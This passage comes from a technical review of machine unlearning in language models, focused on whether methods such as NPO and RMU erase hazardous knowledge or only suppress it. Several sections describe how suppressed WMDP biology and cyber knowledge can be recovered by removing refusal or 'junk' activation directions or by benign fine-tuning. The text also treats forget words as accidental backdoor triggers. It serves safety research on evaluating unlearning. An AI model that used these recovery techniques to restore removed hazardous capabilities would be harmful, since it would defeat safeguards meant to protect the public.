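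Li and colleagues tested the idea on gradient ascent and NPO. They sampled many answers to the TOFU forget questions from the original model and sorted them by probability. The most probable fifth were also the closest in meaning to the forget answers. Both methods at first raised this group's probability. It later fell under gradient ascent as the model broke down, but stayed high under NPO. The answers generated after NPO were nearly as close in meaning to the forget answers as this group was, and much closer than those of the retrained reference model.

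These experiments show probability moving to paraphrases, which is a different failure from a confident "Venice". If a paraphrase replaces the original answer, the model still outputs the fact, so unlearning has not even suppressed it. Shankar and colleagues argue that completely suppressing an answer necessarily moves some probability to other answers with the same meaning. This claim is too strong, because probabilities must also add up to one in the retrained reference model, which doesn't produce the answer in other words.

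The second-ranked token does not always gain probability. *ReLearn* (2025) examined the top five candidate tokens after unlearning. In a Llama 2 model with several likely candidates, NPO moved the second-ranked token into first place, and gradient ascent went on to suppress that token too, until the probability was spread over random tokens. In a Gemma model with a single dominant candidate, the probability spread over random tokens without another token becoming dominant first. The Gemma result fits the formula, since competitors that start out equal gain equally. The later suppression of the leading competitor in Llama does not fit, because under the formula that competitor always gains. However, the formula assumes a single example and fixed features, while real training changes the features on hundreds of texts at once.

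To detect a risen competitor, one can compare the correct token's logit with the average of all the logits. If the difference is about the same as before unlearning but the probability has collapsed, something else has risen. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, turned this difference into a forget loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = z_t - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{j} z_j$$

where $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Raising "Venice" by 10 now reduces the loss by only 10 divided by the size of the vocabulary, which is almost nothing. The loss sometimes worked better than the usual one but was unreliable across datasets. They also tried blocking every update that made a weight or an activation larger, so that unlearning could not work by amplifying something else, and this did not make it into their final method either. Amplified competitors therefore seem to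 be only part of the problem, although most of these trials used a tiny model with 14 million weights.

### A changed opening or answer format

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so training can make the whole answer improbable by lowering only the first few of them. Li and colleagues asked an NPO model what language a fictional author writes in. The original answer began with her full name and said that she typically writes her books in English. After unlearning, the model answered, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original answer had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06, and the model's word-overlap score against it had dropped from 1.00 to 0.20, but the new answer was still correct. This example is weak evidence by itself because "English" is also a good guess for an unfamiliar novelist. The comparison with the retrained reference is more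 convincing because it averages over many questions.

NPO is particularly prone to this change because its weight depends on the whole answer. Suppose the rower's answer opens with four tokens that each become about 150 times less probable. The log-ratio of the answer then falls by 20, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the weight drops to 0.24 for every token, including "Trieste". NPO now does little to make "Trieste" less probable, although the model may still produce it if given the opening. Gradient ascent and the token-wise version of NPO keep lowering the probability of each token separately.

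A tester can detect the change by supplying the original opening and measuring the probability of the factual token alone. Rewording the question or asking for another format can also reveal it, since Feng and colleagues found on WMDP that scores can depend heavily on the format.

### A learned refusal

Chat models can already refuse requests. If unlearning strengthened refusal on the forget topic, the hazardous answers would become improbable but the knowledge behind them would remain. In many chat models, a single direction in the residual stream controls refusal. An experimenter can find this direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests, then subtract each activation's component along it. If refusal was hiding the knowledge, this should bring the answers back.

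In 2026 a researcher tried this on six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion weights. Each version had unlearned hazardous biology from WMDP with a different method: gradient difference, NPO, RMU, IDK-AP (which trains the model to say that it doesn't know), NPO with ILU, and RMU with ILU. ILU is a penalty meant to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning.

Only the model with RMU and ILU had a clean refusal direction. Removing it cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 0%. Accuracy on hazardous biology did not recover, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. In the plain RMU model, removing the direction only partly reduced refusals. The IDK-AP model already refused none of the harmful requests. The gradient-difference model and both NPO models produced text too broken for the researcher to interpret their refusal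 rates.

So the only clean test was on a method without an output loss, and it provides little evidence about NPO or gradient difference. Refusal is an unlikely explanation for those models because their text is broken, and a refusal is normally a fluent sentence. The test could also miss a separate mechanism for claiming ignorance, because refusing to explain how to build a bomb and saying "I don't know" may depend on different directions.

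The same researcher tried two other ways to recover the knowledge. The first was to average the difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on forget prompts, and remove the resulting direction from the unlearned model. The second was to fine-tune the unlearned model on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. The original model scored 73.2% on the biology questions, where random guessing would score 25%.

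| Unlearning method | Biology, before → after removing the direction | Biology, before → after maths training | MMLU, before → after maths training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | no confirmed recovery | 26.4 → 54.1 | 24.9 → 54.7 |
| NPO | 26.6 → 56.4 | 26.8 → 49.3 | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| NPO with ILU | no confirmed recovery | 27.2 → 44.3 | 54.7 → 57.1 |
| RMU | 28.0 → 53.9 | 28.1 → 69.5 | 62.5 → 59.2 |
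| RMU with ILU | 34.3 → 57.9 | 34.0 → 57.8 | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| IDK-AP | 34.9 → 42.1 | 35.2 → 40.4 | 47.3 → 41.1 |

Removing one direction recovered 64% of what the NPO model had lost on the biology questions. That figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of 16 configurations, but removing random directions produced no significant recovery. A single direction cannot hold the answers to more than a thousand questions, so the knowledge must have come from the unlearned model's own weights. The model could pick the right letter more often, but it still wrote incoherent text and could not explain anything, so the researcher hesitates to call the result genuine recovery.

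Gradient difference is a clear case of general damage. Its model scored at chance on MMLU even though its training included a retain loss. Training on school mathematics then raised its MMLU and biology scores by nearly the same amount. The researcher therefore regards the biology gain as confounded, and the result leaves open whether anything specific to biology had been suppressed. But school mathematics doesn't teach virology, so much of the biology knowledge was probably still in the weights, and general damage kept the model from using it. Some of the gain may also come from better guessing, since a model that reads competently can often rule out an implausible option.

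Multiple-choice scores overstate how much knowledge comes back. The researcher had the two RMU models generate text for a small sample of questions that they answered correctly only after the direction was removed. The text supported the chosen answer in 40% and 47% of cases. For questions that the models had answered correctly all along, the shares were 63% and 60%, so unlearning had also damaged their ability to explain answers that they could still choose.

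### Damage to features that many texts share

To complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a model needs the fact itself, but it also has to represent the meaning of "capital" and predict a place name after "is". Damaging any of these abilities lowers the probability of "Paris". All of them are strongly active on this sentence, so the smallest weight change that lowers the probability will damage them.

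Sondej and colleagues unlearned that one sentence to measure how far this damage spreads. The model also lost "Rome" as the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly as it lost "Paris". The effect was somewhat stronger for countries closer to France and very weak in languages with a different alphabet. The probability of wrong completions, such as "Paris" for Italy, did not fall in the same way. The group tentatively suggests that the model had mostly lost its understanding of the English word "capital" in this kind of sentence.

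If so, that would explain why relearning is fast. Much text depends on knowing what "capital" means, so almost any further training on such text repairs that knowledge, and "Paris" returns along with "Rome". By the same reasoning, a model that has unlearned dangerous biology by damaging its knowledge of biology in general could recover it from harmless biology texts. To check for such damage, a tester can ask the model about neighbouring facts that are in neither the forget set nor the retain set, and see whether they disappear and return together with the forgotten ones.

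The group then ran hundreds of small experiments on three models with 14 million to one billion weights. In most of them, they tried to remove the ability to write Python code while keeping ordinary English. Each trial ended with a fixed amount of retraining on Python, and they judged methods by how high the loss on Python remained afterwards. They rejected any setting that raised the retain loss by more than 0.05. Almost every method produced a high forget loss, but retraining typically brought it straight back down.

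Avoiding damage in the first place helped most. Gradient difference lets the forget loss damage shared features and relies on the retain loss to repair them. The group's alternative, Disruption Masking, compares the forget and retain gradients for each weight and changes the weight only if the forget update would also lower the retain loss. Adding two more components produced MUDMAN, which beat TAR, an earlier method designed to resist relearning, by 40%. Most of the advantage came from the mask. Many of the changes made by the unselective methods therefore did not last.

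The experiments support the practical advice better than the explanation behind it. A method that does less damage can apply more unlearning to the forget set before reaching the same limit on the retain loss, and that alone could make relearning slower. Showing that relearning works by repairing shared features would require tracking those features during retraining. The improvement on WMDP's biology questions was also smaller than the researchers had hoped, which they attribute to remaining damage to shared features and to a forget set of general biology texts that overlapped little with the questions.

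### RMU and its "junk" direction

All these changes could look like consequences of a loss that depends only on output probabilities. RMU is a useful comparison because its loss has no such term. It works on the activations $a_\ell$ at one chosen layer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{RMU} = \mathbb{E}_F\,\lVert a_\ell - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_R\,\lVert a_\ell - a_\ell^0 \rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is a random direction fixed throughout training, $c$ is a large number, $a_\ell^0$ is the original model's activation, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain loss. The loss is meant to move activations on forget text towards an arbitrary point while keeping those on retain text unchanged.

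In 2024 researchers compared the activations of Zephyr-7B, a chat model with seven billion weights, before and after RMU. On hazardous prompts, the two models' activations were similar up to layer 8, the layer that the loss targets. There the unlearned model's activations became much larger and pointed in a different direction. The model had learned to add a large, meaningless vector, which the researchers called "junk", to the residual stream whenever a hazardous topic came up. The later layers could not process the result, so the model produced gibberish.

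The researchers estimated this vector separately for biology and cybersecurity, from the average difference between the two models' activations, and removed both directions. The model became coherent again and regained about 45% of the accuracy it had lost on cybersecurity and about 71% on hazardous biology, so most of its biology knowledge had remained intact.

What is still missing may really be lost. This version of RMU trains only the MLP weights that hold the value vectors. To write junk on hazardous prompts, it probably has to change the value vectors of neurons active on those prompts, which would overwrite part of what they stored. The researchers suggested this explanation, but their preliminary checks were inconclusive.

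RMU suppresses knowledge without an output loss, so the output loss cannot be the whole cause of suppression. But RMU is weaker evidence about which changes training produces when the loss doesn't specify them, because its loss sets the junk direction in advance, whereas the gradient-ascent and NPO losses don't specify that the model should favour "Venice" or forget what "capital" means. With all three methods, the forget loss can become low while much of the stored knowledge stays unchanged.

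## Where in the network do the changes land?

RMU's loss specifies which layer to disturb. The gradient ascent and NPO losses depend only on the model's output, and their gradients reach every layer, so training determines which layers change. The location matters because a change in the last few layers can keep a fact out of the output while earlier layers still retrieve it.

### How a transformer recalls a fact

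*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) gives an influential account of recall, based on intervening on attention between positions to find where information passes to the answer. Suppose the prompt is the rower's name followed by "grew up in". Early MLP layers add many of her attributes, such as her sport, nationality and home town, to the residual stream at the last token of her name. Information about the relation, "grew up in", travels to the last position of the prompt. Attention heads at that position then extract the attribute that fits the relation, and "Trieste" gets a high logit. The heads do more than copy, because their own weights often link subjects to attributes.

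*ZeroUnlearn* (2026) used causal tracing on 1,000 prompts to measure which MLP layers matter most. This procedure corrupts the model's representation of the subject until the correct answer becomes less likely, then restores the original activations of particular MLP layers and records how much of the lost probability returns. In each model, the large effects came from a run of neighbouring layers.

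This account fits some models less well. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more to recall at the subject's last token than the MLPs do. Searching only the MLP value vectors of such a model for a fact may mean looking in the wrong place.

### Why the last layers might change most

The gradient has a more direct route to the late layers. Let $h$ be the final vector at the last position and $u_t$ the row of the unembedding matrix for "Trieste". Leaving out normalization, the logit is $z_t = u_t \cdot h$. For a neuron with coefficient $m_i$ and value vector $v_i$,

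$$\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial v_i} = m_i\,J^\top u_t$$

where $J$ describes how a small change in what the neuron writes alters $h$. For a last-layer neuron at the last position, $J$ is the identity matrix, so a training step on $v_i$ acts directly on the logit of "Trieste". A neuron that writes the home town at the rower's name has no such direct route. Its output affects the answer only through attention heads, which pass on part of it.

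Early features also tend to be used on a lot of text outside the forget set. Suppose an early feature for "Italian athlete" has an activation of 2, and ten late weights of 3 each connect it to ten different continuations, adding 6 to the score of each. Setting the feature to zero removes that 6 from "Trieste" and from the other nine continuations, so a retain loss on text containing those nine will penalize the change. Setting one late weight to zero lowers only the score of "Trieste", which the retain loss will penalize only if the retain set mentions another Italian athlete from Trieste.

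*Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that unlearning in the deep layers of multilingual models failed to erase the knowledge, while unlearning in shallow layers erased it but ruined representations that many languages share.

The sharing argument doesn't explain why a value vector that stores only the rower's home town would survive. That vector doesn't help the model predict the retained text, so a retain loss wouldn't protect it. If it survives, the more likely reason is that the smallest change that meets the unlearning objective falls mostly on more active features.

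Studies also differ on where training has the largest effect. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that gradient ascent most affected the early layers of Llama-2-7B. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that changes to the attention weights of a one-billion-parameter Llama model grew from shallow to deep layers. Those changes came from a task vector rather than from gradient ascent or NPO, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

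### Coefficients or value vectors?

In 2024 Hong and colleagues tried to find out which components are responsible for the effect of unlearning. They chose ten well-known concepts for each model, such as Harry Potter for LLaMA2-7B-chat and the Olympic Games for OLMo-7B, and unlearned them using passages from OLMo's pretraining data and from a replica of LLaMA's. They used DPO and a version of gradient difference with a KL penalty. Then they restored one kind of component at a time to its original state, across five neighbouring layers, and left the rest of the unlearned model unchanged.

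Their recovery score compares logits over the next 30 tokens, averaged over ten questions per concept:

$$\text{KRS} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}(L_{\text{restored}},\,L_{\text{original}})}{\text{MSE}(L_{\text{unlearned}},\,L_{\text{original}})}$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between two sets of logits. The score is 0 if restoring the component doesn't reduce this error and 1 if it brings back the original logits exactly. At 0.8, the squared error has shrunk to a fifth, so the typical logit error is still about 45% of what it was. The score doesn't measure how often the correct answer returned.

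| Restored component | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| Value vectors, in any layers | below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, from the middle layers on | above 0.3 |
| Coefficients in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | above 0.9 at the peak |

It is tempting to conclude from the first row alone that training had left the value vectors unchanged. If it had rewritten them, putting the originals back should have helped. But a neuron contributes the product of its coefficient and its value vector, so restoring one does nothing while the other is zero. For the neuron described earlier, with a coefficient of 3 and a value vector worth 2 per unit:

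| What training set to zero | Contribution after unlearning | After restoring the value vector | After restoring the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Value vector | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Restoring the value vectors recovered nothing, which rules out only the middle case. The coefficient experiment rules out the last case. Hong and colleagues restored the original coefficients but kept the unlearned model's value vectors, and this recovered most of the original logits. If training had substantially rewritten the value vectors, the restored coefficients would have multiplied the wrong vectors. Together, the two results imply that the value vectors had hardly changed, at least in the layers where restoring coefficients worked.

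Those were mainly the last layers, which limits what we can conclude about stored facts. A last-layer value vector that promotes "Trieste" can help predict that word in any text. A model never trained on text about the rower would have it too, so finding it intact doesn't show that the link between her name and the town has survived. The earlier objection, that the patch itself may have supplied the answer, also applies here.

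The evidence is weaker for the middle layers, where the fact is more likely to be stored. Restoring coefficients from about the 20th layer onwards also brought considerable recovery, which suggests that the value vectors there still worked. Restoring the value vectors in those layers brought no recovery, but suppression in later layers could have hidden any benefit. Comparing the weights directly would avoid this problem, as Lee, Bai and colleagues did for toxic value vectors after DPO.

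A neuron's coefficient can fall because its own pattern changed, or because earlier layers now send it a different vector, as happened in the toxicity study. The changed weights are therefore not necessarily in the last layers.

In a stricter version of their experiment, Hong and colleagues restored one component while holding the others at their unlearned values, including those in later layers. Restoring attention then scored only about 0.08 on LLaMA and 0.2 on OLMo, while restoring the last three layers' coefficients still scored 0.8 or more. Restoring attention had therefore helped in the original experiment mainly by changing the input to the late neurons, so part of the cause lay upstream of them. This fits a result in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025), where updating only the last two layers led to poor unlearning despite large gradients there.

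Because late layers process all text, Hong and colleagues predicted that changing those layers' coefficients would affect unrelated answers. They tested DPO, gradient difference, and NPO with and without a KL penalty, and measured how much the wording of each model's answers overlapped before and after unlearning. As training changed the answers about the target concept, it also changed the answers to 50 unrelated questions. This is weak evidence that the changes are in late layers, since damage to shared early features would also affect unrelated answers.

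### Which layers' activations change?

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, 2026) traced the effect of unlearning through the layers more directly. They translated TOFU from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on its invented authors, and then unlearned two of them (1%). The main method was DPO, with replies such as "I don't know" as the preferred answers and a KL penalty on the retain set. They repeated parts of the study with gradient ascent and NPO.

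For each forget question, Xiang and colleagues compared Qwen's hidden state before and after unlearning, using cosine similarity at the last token of the prompt. Similarity stayed very high through the first two-thirds of the layers and then dropped sharply, though in Chinese it fell somewhat more in the early and middle layers. They conclude that unlearning mostly alters the late stage, in which the model turns an internal representation into words, and leaves the earlier encoding of the knowledge largely intact.

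As with weights, a cosine similarity near 1 between activations can hide the loss of a small component. Xiang and colleagues also note that even unrelated questions produce similar vectors, and that similarity doesn't guarantee that the model retrieves or uses the same fact.

The choice of token is a more serious problem. In the account of recall above, early layers assemble the rower's attributes at her name, and the home town reaches the last token only in later layers. If training had wiped the home town from the stream at her name, the early states at the last token could still look unchanged. They would start to differ at the layers where attention normally copies the home town across. Erasure at the name and suppression near the output would therefore produce much the same curve.

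Differences also build up along the residual stream, since each layer adds its output to what it receives. Small weight changes in every layer can produce activations that differ little in early layers and more in later ones. The sharp late drop suggests something more than steady accumulation, but it doesn't show where the weights changed.

Another analysis in the same study gave less clear results. Xiang and colleagues projected the hidden states onto the two directions in which they varied most. For Chinese questions, the states before and after unlearning were clearly separate by layer 10. For English questions, they often stayed in one broad cluster, although the two states for the same question were some distance apart.

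From the earliest layers on, the unlearned model also differed from the base model, which was not trained on TOFU. Xiang and colleagues take this as support for suppression. But even a perfectly unlearned model ought to differ from the base model, because it should retain knowledge of the other 198 authors. The proper comparison would be a model trained on those 198 authors alone.

Their best evidence that the facts survived comes from an intervention. They trained a second copy of the model to unlearn a different group of authors and averaged the resulting change in activations at each layer. Then they subtracted that average change from the activations of the first unlearned model. The change was computed from questions about other authors, so it could hardly have supplied the missing facts. Subtracting it recovered over half of the lost performance on the English forget questions in Qwen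 when applied to middle and later layers, and about 90% of the lost knowledge in Gemma. Random directions of the same size helped much less.

These figures are upper bounds because the researchers tuned the intervention's strength on the forget questions themselves. There is also no retrained reference model to show how many answers a model gets right when it guesses instead of refusing. But guessing is unlikely to explain most of such a large recovery on questions about invented people. The intervention also worked for gradient ascent and NPO, so the result doesn't depend on training the model to say "I don't know".

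The multilingual results also suggest that the change isn't confined to the wording of one language. One Qwen model had learned about the authors in Turkish and scored only 11% on English questions about the forget authors. Unlearning them in English still lowered its Turkish score from 99% to 44%. If training had altered only the layers that choose English words, the Turkish answers should have survived, so the change must have affected something the two languages share. Consistent with this, the direction that Xiang and colleagues extracted from English questions recovered some answers in the other languages.

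### When the reference also recovers

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) restored internal features in a different kind of model, an image classifier. They took ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on many labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, which each have ten classes. They then applied 12 unlearning methods to one class at a time, such as birds in CIFAR-10 or petrol pumps in ImageNette.

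The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder to find which features the model relied on to recognize birds. This is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope that each feature stands for something recognizable. They then picked the features most specific to the forgotten class. Removing these features from the original model cut its accuracy on that class by more than 80 percentage points and changed its accuracy on the other classes by less than one.

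In the unlearned model, they then moved each selected feature from its current value $a_{\text{unl}}$ towards and past its value in the original, $a_{\text{orig}}$:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a_{\text{unl}} + 10\,(a_{\text{orig}} - a_{\text{unl}})$$

The remaining layers processed the result as usual. If accuracy on the forgotten class rose, Jang and colleagues counted the class as suppressed. Some of their results, as accuracy on the forgotten class:

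| Method | Birds, before | Birds, restored at layer 8 / layer 10 | Petrol pumps, before | Petrol pumps, restored at layer 8 / layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvNegGrad, a relative of gradient ascent | 0% | 100% / 100% | 0% | 1% / 82% |
| SCRUB | 6% | 100% / 100% | 0% | 0.3% / 96% |
| EU-K, which resets layers | 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Retraining from the pretrained model | 0% | 96% / 99% | 0% | 43% / 99% |

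The last row makes the other recoveries hard to interpret, because the retrained model recovered the forgotten class almost completely even though it never saw that class during fine-tuning. Jang and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which had already taught the model features that distinguish birds. If they are right, the class was recoverable in all these models because none of the procedures removed those features.

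The intervention may also have supplied the answer. If the original model gives a bird feature the value 2 and the unlearned model gives it 0, the formula sets it to 20, ten times its normal strength. Any model that still has a class for birds might respond to a signal that strong. Recovery on this test is therefore not evidence that the unlearned model retains more knowledge than a retrained one.

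EU-K's zeros should be read with similar caution. Jang and colleagues treat them as evidence of deletion and recommend changing the intermediate layers that hold the relevant features. But layers retrained from random weights can develop a different internal code and may be unable to use features from the original model. The restoration would then fail even if other traces of the class remained.

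Recovery on petrol pumps was much stronger at layer 10 than at layer 8 for most methods, while several methods already reached 100% on birds at layer 8. This pattern may not carry over to facts in a language model, since the study covered whole classes of images. It also tested only layers 8 to 10. Jang and colleagues also caution that sparse autoencoders can find apparent features even in networks with random weights.

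### Depth varies with method and learning rate

Lee and colleagues' activation patching score is a better way to compare an unlearned model with a retrained one. It measures how much harm the unlearned model's hidden states do when copied into the original model, as a share of the harm done by the retrained model's states. In their check on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, versions trained without a tenth, half and all of the forget set scored 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00, roughly in line with the share of the set left out.

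The score can be followed through the 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15, for the question described earlier, on which the logit lens wrongly indicated erasure. The reference's states did negligible harm in the first few layers because the fact had not yet reached the positions that predict the answer. The unlearned model's states did 11% as much harm as the reference's at layer 9, 23% at layer 13 and 25% at layer 15, so most of the knowledge was still usable even at the end of the network.

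Other methods went considerably deeper. Lee and colleagues chose the best settings for each method by measures of the output and utility, without using the patching score. The resulting models had these scores on TOFU, where 0 means intact knowledge and 1 means erasure to the level of the reference:

| Method | Patching score |
|---|---|
| UNDIAL (imitates the original's predictions with the correct token's logit lowered) | 0.87 |
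| AltPO (prefers an invented alternative answer) | 0.82 |
| SimNPO | 0.74 |
| IdkDPO (prefers "I don't know") | 0.69 |
| RMU | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.62 |
| Gradient difference | 0.52 |
| IdkNLL (ordinary training on "I don't know") | 0.25 |

A threshold score of 0.77 best separated models trained with the forget data from those trained without it. NPO and gradient difference score below this threshold but far from zero, so it would be too strong to claim that such methods never change the internal representation of a fact.

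However, a high score can overstate erasure because damaged activations also raise it. RMU's score of 0.67 is therefore compatible with the earlier finding that removing a junk direction restored much of the knowledge RMU had hidden.

The score also varies with the kind of question. One IdkNLL model scored 0.62 on yes/no questions and at most 0.05 on all other types. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" works as a negation of "yes" and so changes deeper layers, but does not negate a name or a book title.

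Their procedure allows a simpler explanation, which is that training changed only how answers begin. They supply the original answer up to the fact, for instance "The author's full name is", and measure only the fact itself. Supplying this opening would bypass the change for every type of question except yes/no, where "Yes" is the first word of the answer and there is no opening to supply.

The learning rate also matters. When Lee and colleagues also used the patching score to choose settings, the best NPO model was trained at $5 \times 10^{-5}$ instead of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, again for ten passes. Its score was 0.20 higher, at about 0.82, above the line between the two groups of models. Jain and colleagues had likewise found that higher learning rates preserved less of the original computation. NPO's shallow effect thus seems to depend partly on how developers usually run it, although a higher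 rate may also raise the score by damaging activations.

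## Does the retain loss teach the model to block a topic?

Developers usually combine gradient ascent or NPO with a retain loss, because otherwise the model loses too many of its other abilities. But the retain loss may also encourage suppression. It penalizes any change that affects retain text, so an easy way to keep both losses low is to detect the forget topic and disrupt the answer only when it comes up. A single mechanism of this kind, called a topic gate, can block thousands of answers, while erasure has to change the weights behind each one.

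*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose value vector promotes the word "John". The neuron contributes to answers about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and about the author of the fourth Gospel. Rewriting the value vector to remove the hacking fact would also weaken the Gospel fact. A retain loss on biblical text would penalize that change, and so could protect the stored hacking fact. Lowering the neuron's coefficient only on text about hacking avoids this conflict.

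### The ten-weight example with a retain loss

In the earlier example, ten weights of 1 store the rower's home town, and a shared feature with an activation of 10 starts with a weight of 0 on "Trieste". Now add a topic feature that has an activation of 5 on text about athletes, is inactive on everything else, and also starts with a weight of 0. Suppose the retain text activates only the shared feature, again at 10. If the shared weight changes by $\Delta s$, the logit of "Trieste" on retain text changes by $10\,\Delta s$. A simple stand-in for joint training is to look for the smallest weight change that lowers the logit by 10 on the forget text, with a penalty for disturbing the retain text:

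$$\min_{\Delta w}\; \lVert \Delta w \rVert^2 + \lambda\,(10\,\Delta s)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \cdot \Delta w = -10$$

The penalty multiplies the cost of changing the shared weight by $1 + 100\lambda$ and leaves the other costs alone. Each weight then changes in proportion to its feature's activation divided by its cost:

| Weight of the retain penalty, $\lambda$ | Drop supplied by the shared feature (also the drop on retain text) | Drop supplied by the topic feature | Each fact weight afterwards |
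|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.41 | 1.85 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 2.06 | 5.67 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 6.95 | 0.72 |
| No change allowed on retain text | 0 | 7.14 | 0.71 |

With the retain loss, unlearning blocks the topic instead of damaging the model generally. The retain loss doesn't cause the suppression in this example, because even more of the fact survives without it.

A real network can learn a sharper gate than this linear one, because an MLP neuron can stay almost inactive until the evidence for a topic passes a threshold. While the neuron's coefficient is near zero on retain text, the retain loss hardly affects its value vector, just as the forget loss cannot change the value vector of an inactive neuron. Training can then make the neuron's effect on the forget topic very large while barely raising the retain loss.

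### Distant and closely related retain text

The retain set determines which features the gate can use. If it contains only recipes and school mathematics, the gate can use a feature for athletes, and the model may become unable to answer questions about any athlete. If the retain set also includes biographies of other athletes, that gate would raise the retain loss. Training would then have to use a narrower feature, such as one that responds to the rower's name.

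Suppose this name feature has an activation of only 2. With the shared and athlete features both ruled out, it supplies 2.86 of the required drop of 10, and each fact weight falls to 0.29. If the retain set ruled out the name feature too, the fact weights would have to fall to zero. Closely related retain text should therefore narrow the gate, and may also shift more of the change onto the stored fact. But narrowing the gate doesn't guarantee more erasure, because a name feature with an activation of 10 would leave the fact weights at 0.91.

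Related text can also protect the knowledge itself, as in the "John" example. This is hard to avoid in cybersecurity, where attackers and system administrators need many of the same facts. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* reports that the researchers checked 128 questions from the cybersecurity part of WMDP (WMDP-cyber) and judged 20 of them harmless, including one about which command changes a file's permissions.

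Unlearning on TOFU and WMDP should therefore tend to produce different gates. TOFU's retain set describes other invented authors in the same question-and-answer format, so a gate has to respond to the forgotten authors' names. WMDP uses documents for unlearning but separately written questions for the test. A gate that responded only to details of those documents would miss many questions, while one that responded to cybersecurity in general would catch most of them.

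### Low scores without erasure

In the forum discussion *Could you elaborate on what you mean about unlearning techniques during pretraining?*, one commenter guessed that RMU adds a topic gate to the model, something like "if(harmful) then add a big vector", and leaves everything else unchanged. The analysis of RMU's "junk" direction described earlier found much the same thing.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) shows that a gate alone can produce a good benchmark result. The method leaves Zephyr-7B's weights unchanged and, while the model runs, redirects its activations away from those typical of the forget topic. The researchers chose the layer and strength of the redirection by trying several combinations. Accuracy on WMDP-cyber fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and MMLU only from 58.9% to 58.1%. Because all the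 original knowledge was still in the weights, a drop to chance with nearly full utility cannot by itself be evidence of erasure.

Scores near chance may even suggest that a method blocks too much. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) estimates the score of a model that has lost only the dangerous knowledge. Its original model, Gemma 2 9B, had an accuracy of 58%. If it guessed on the 108 dangerous questions in the sample and kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless ones, it would score

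$$\frac{0.25 \cdot 108 + 0.58 \cdot 20}{128} \approx 0.30$$

A much lower score would mean that the model had also lost harmless facts, or that a gate was blocking them. This comparison is less useful for weaker models. For Zephyr-7B, the same formula gives 28%, and its difference from 26.5% could easily be chance.

Some unlearned models also behave as if a gate blocks certain topics. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) introduces a method called K-FADE and compares it with RMU. Both methods made the model produce gibberish on a narrow range of text, and their largest changes came on passages that mentioned viruses, hacking or cybersecurity. On everyday instructions, K-FADE changed the outputs less than RMU did. A gate would produce this kind of topic-specific gibberish, but erasing a whole field could also make a model incoherent when asked about it. Researchers have to look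 inside the model to tell the two apart.

### Forget words as backdoor triggers

In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds poisoned examples to the training data so that the model produces a chosen output when a particular word, the trigger, appears, and behaves normally otherwise. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) argues that unlearning creates a backdoor by accident. In this account, the forget set acts as the poisoned data, its words become triggers, and the disturbed activations take the place of the attacker's chosen output. The paper compares the retain loss to a defence because it trains the model to behave normally on other text.

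The retain loss also helps determine which words can act as triggers. The model cannot treat "the" as a sign of the forget topic without raising the retain loss, because the word occurs throughout both the forget set and the retain set. The name of a virus might occur only in the forget set, so it could act as a trigger without raising the retain loss.

If they are right, a word from the forget set should disrupt the answer to a harmless question that contains it. Dang and colleagues call resistance to this retain-robustness. They studied RMU, two of its variants, and DPO, NPO and SimNPO, each of the last three with either a KL or a squared-error penalty to keep its outputs on retain text close to the original model's. They report that unlearned models could misbehave when a retain question contained a single forget word, even though the person asking wasn't trying to attack the model.

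Their theory treats the effect of the forget word as noise. Let $z$ be the hidden representation of the retain question and $z + \epsilon$ its representation with the forget word included. They assume that $\epsilon$ is small and random, averages zero, and has variance $\eta$ in every direction. If $J$ measures how strongly the output depends on the hidden state, a first-order approximation gives the distribution of the change in the output:

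$$\Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; \eta\, J^\top J)$$

The change is therefore large when the word disturbs the hidden state strongly, or when the later layers are sensitive to such disturbances.

This formula would also apply to a model that had never undergone unlearning, because an extra word disturbs the hidden state of any language model. To provide evidence of a backdoor, researchers would need to show that the same word does more damage after unlearning than before. The assumption that the noise has zero mean also fits poorly with a gate. Dang and colleagues support this assumption by showing that the disturbances look roughly normal and centred near zero along the two directions in which they vary most. But RMU's junk vector pushed activations consistently in one direction. Dang and colleagues may therefore be right about the trigger even if the response to it is not random.

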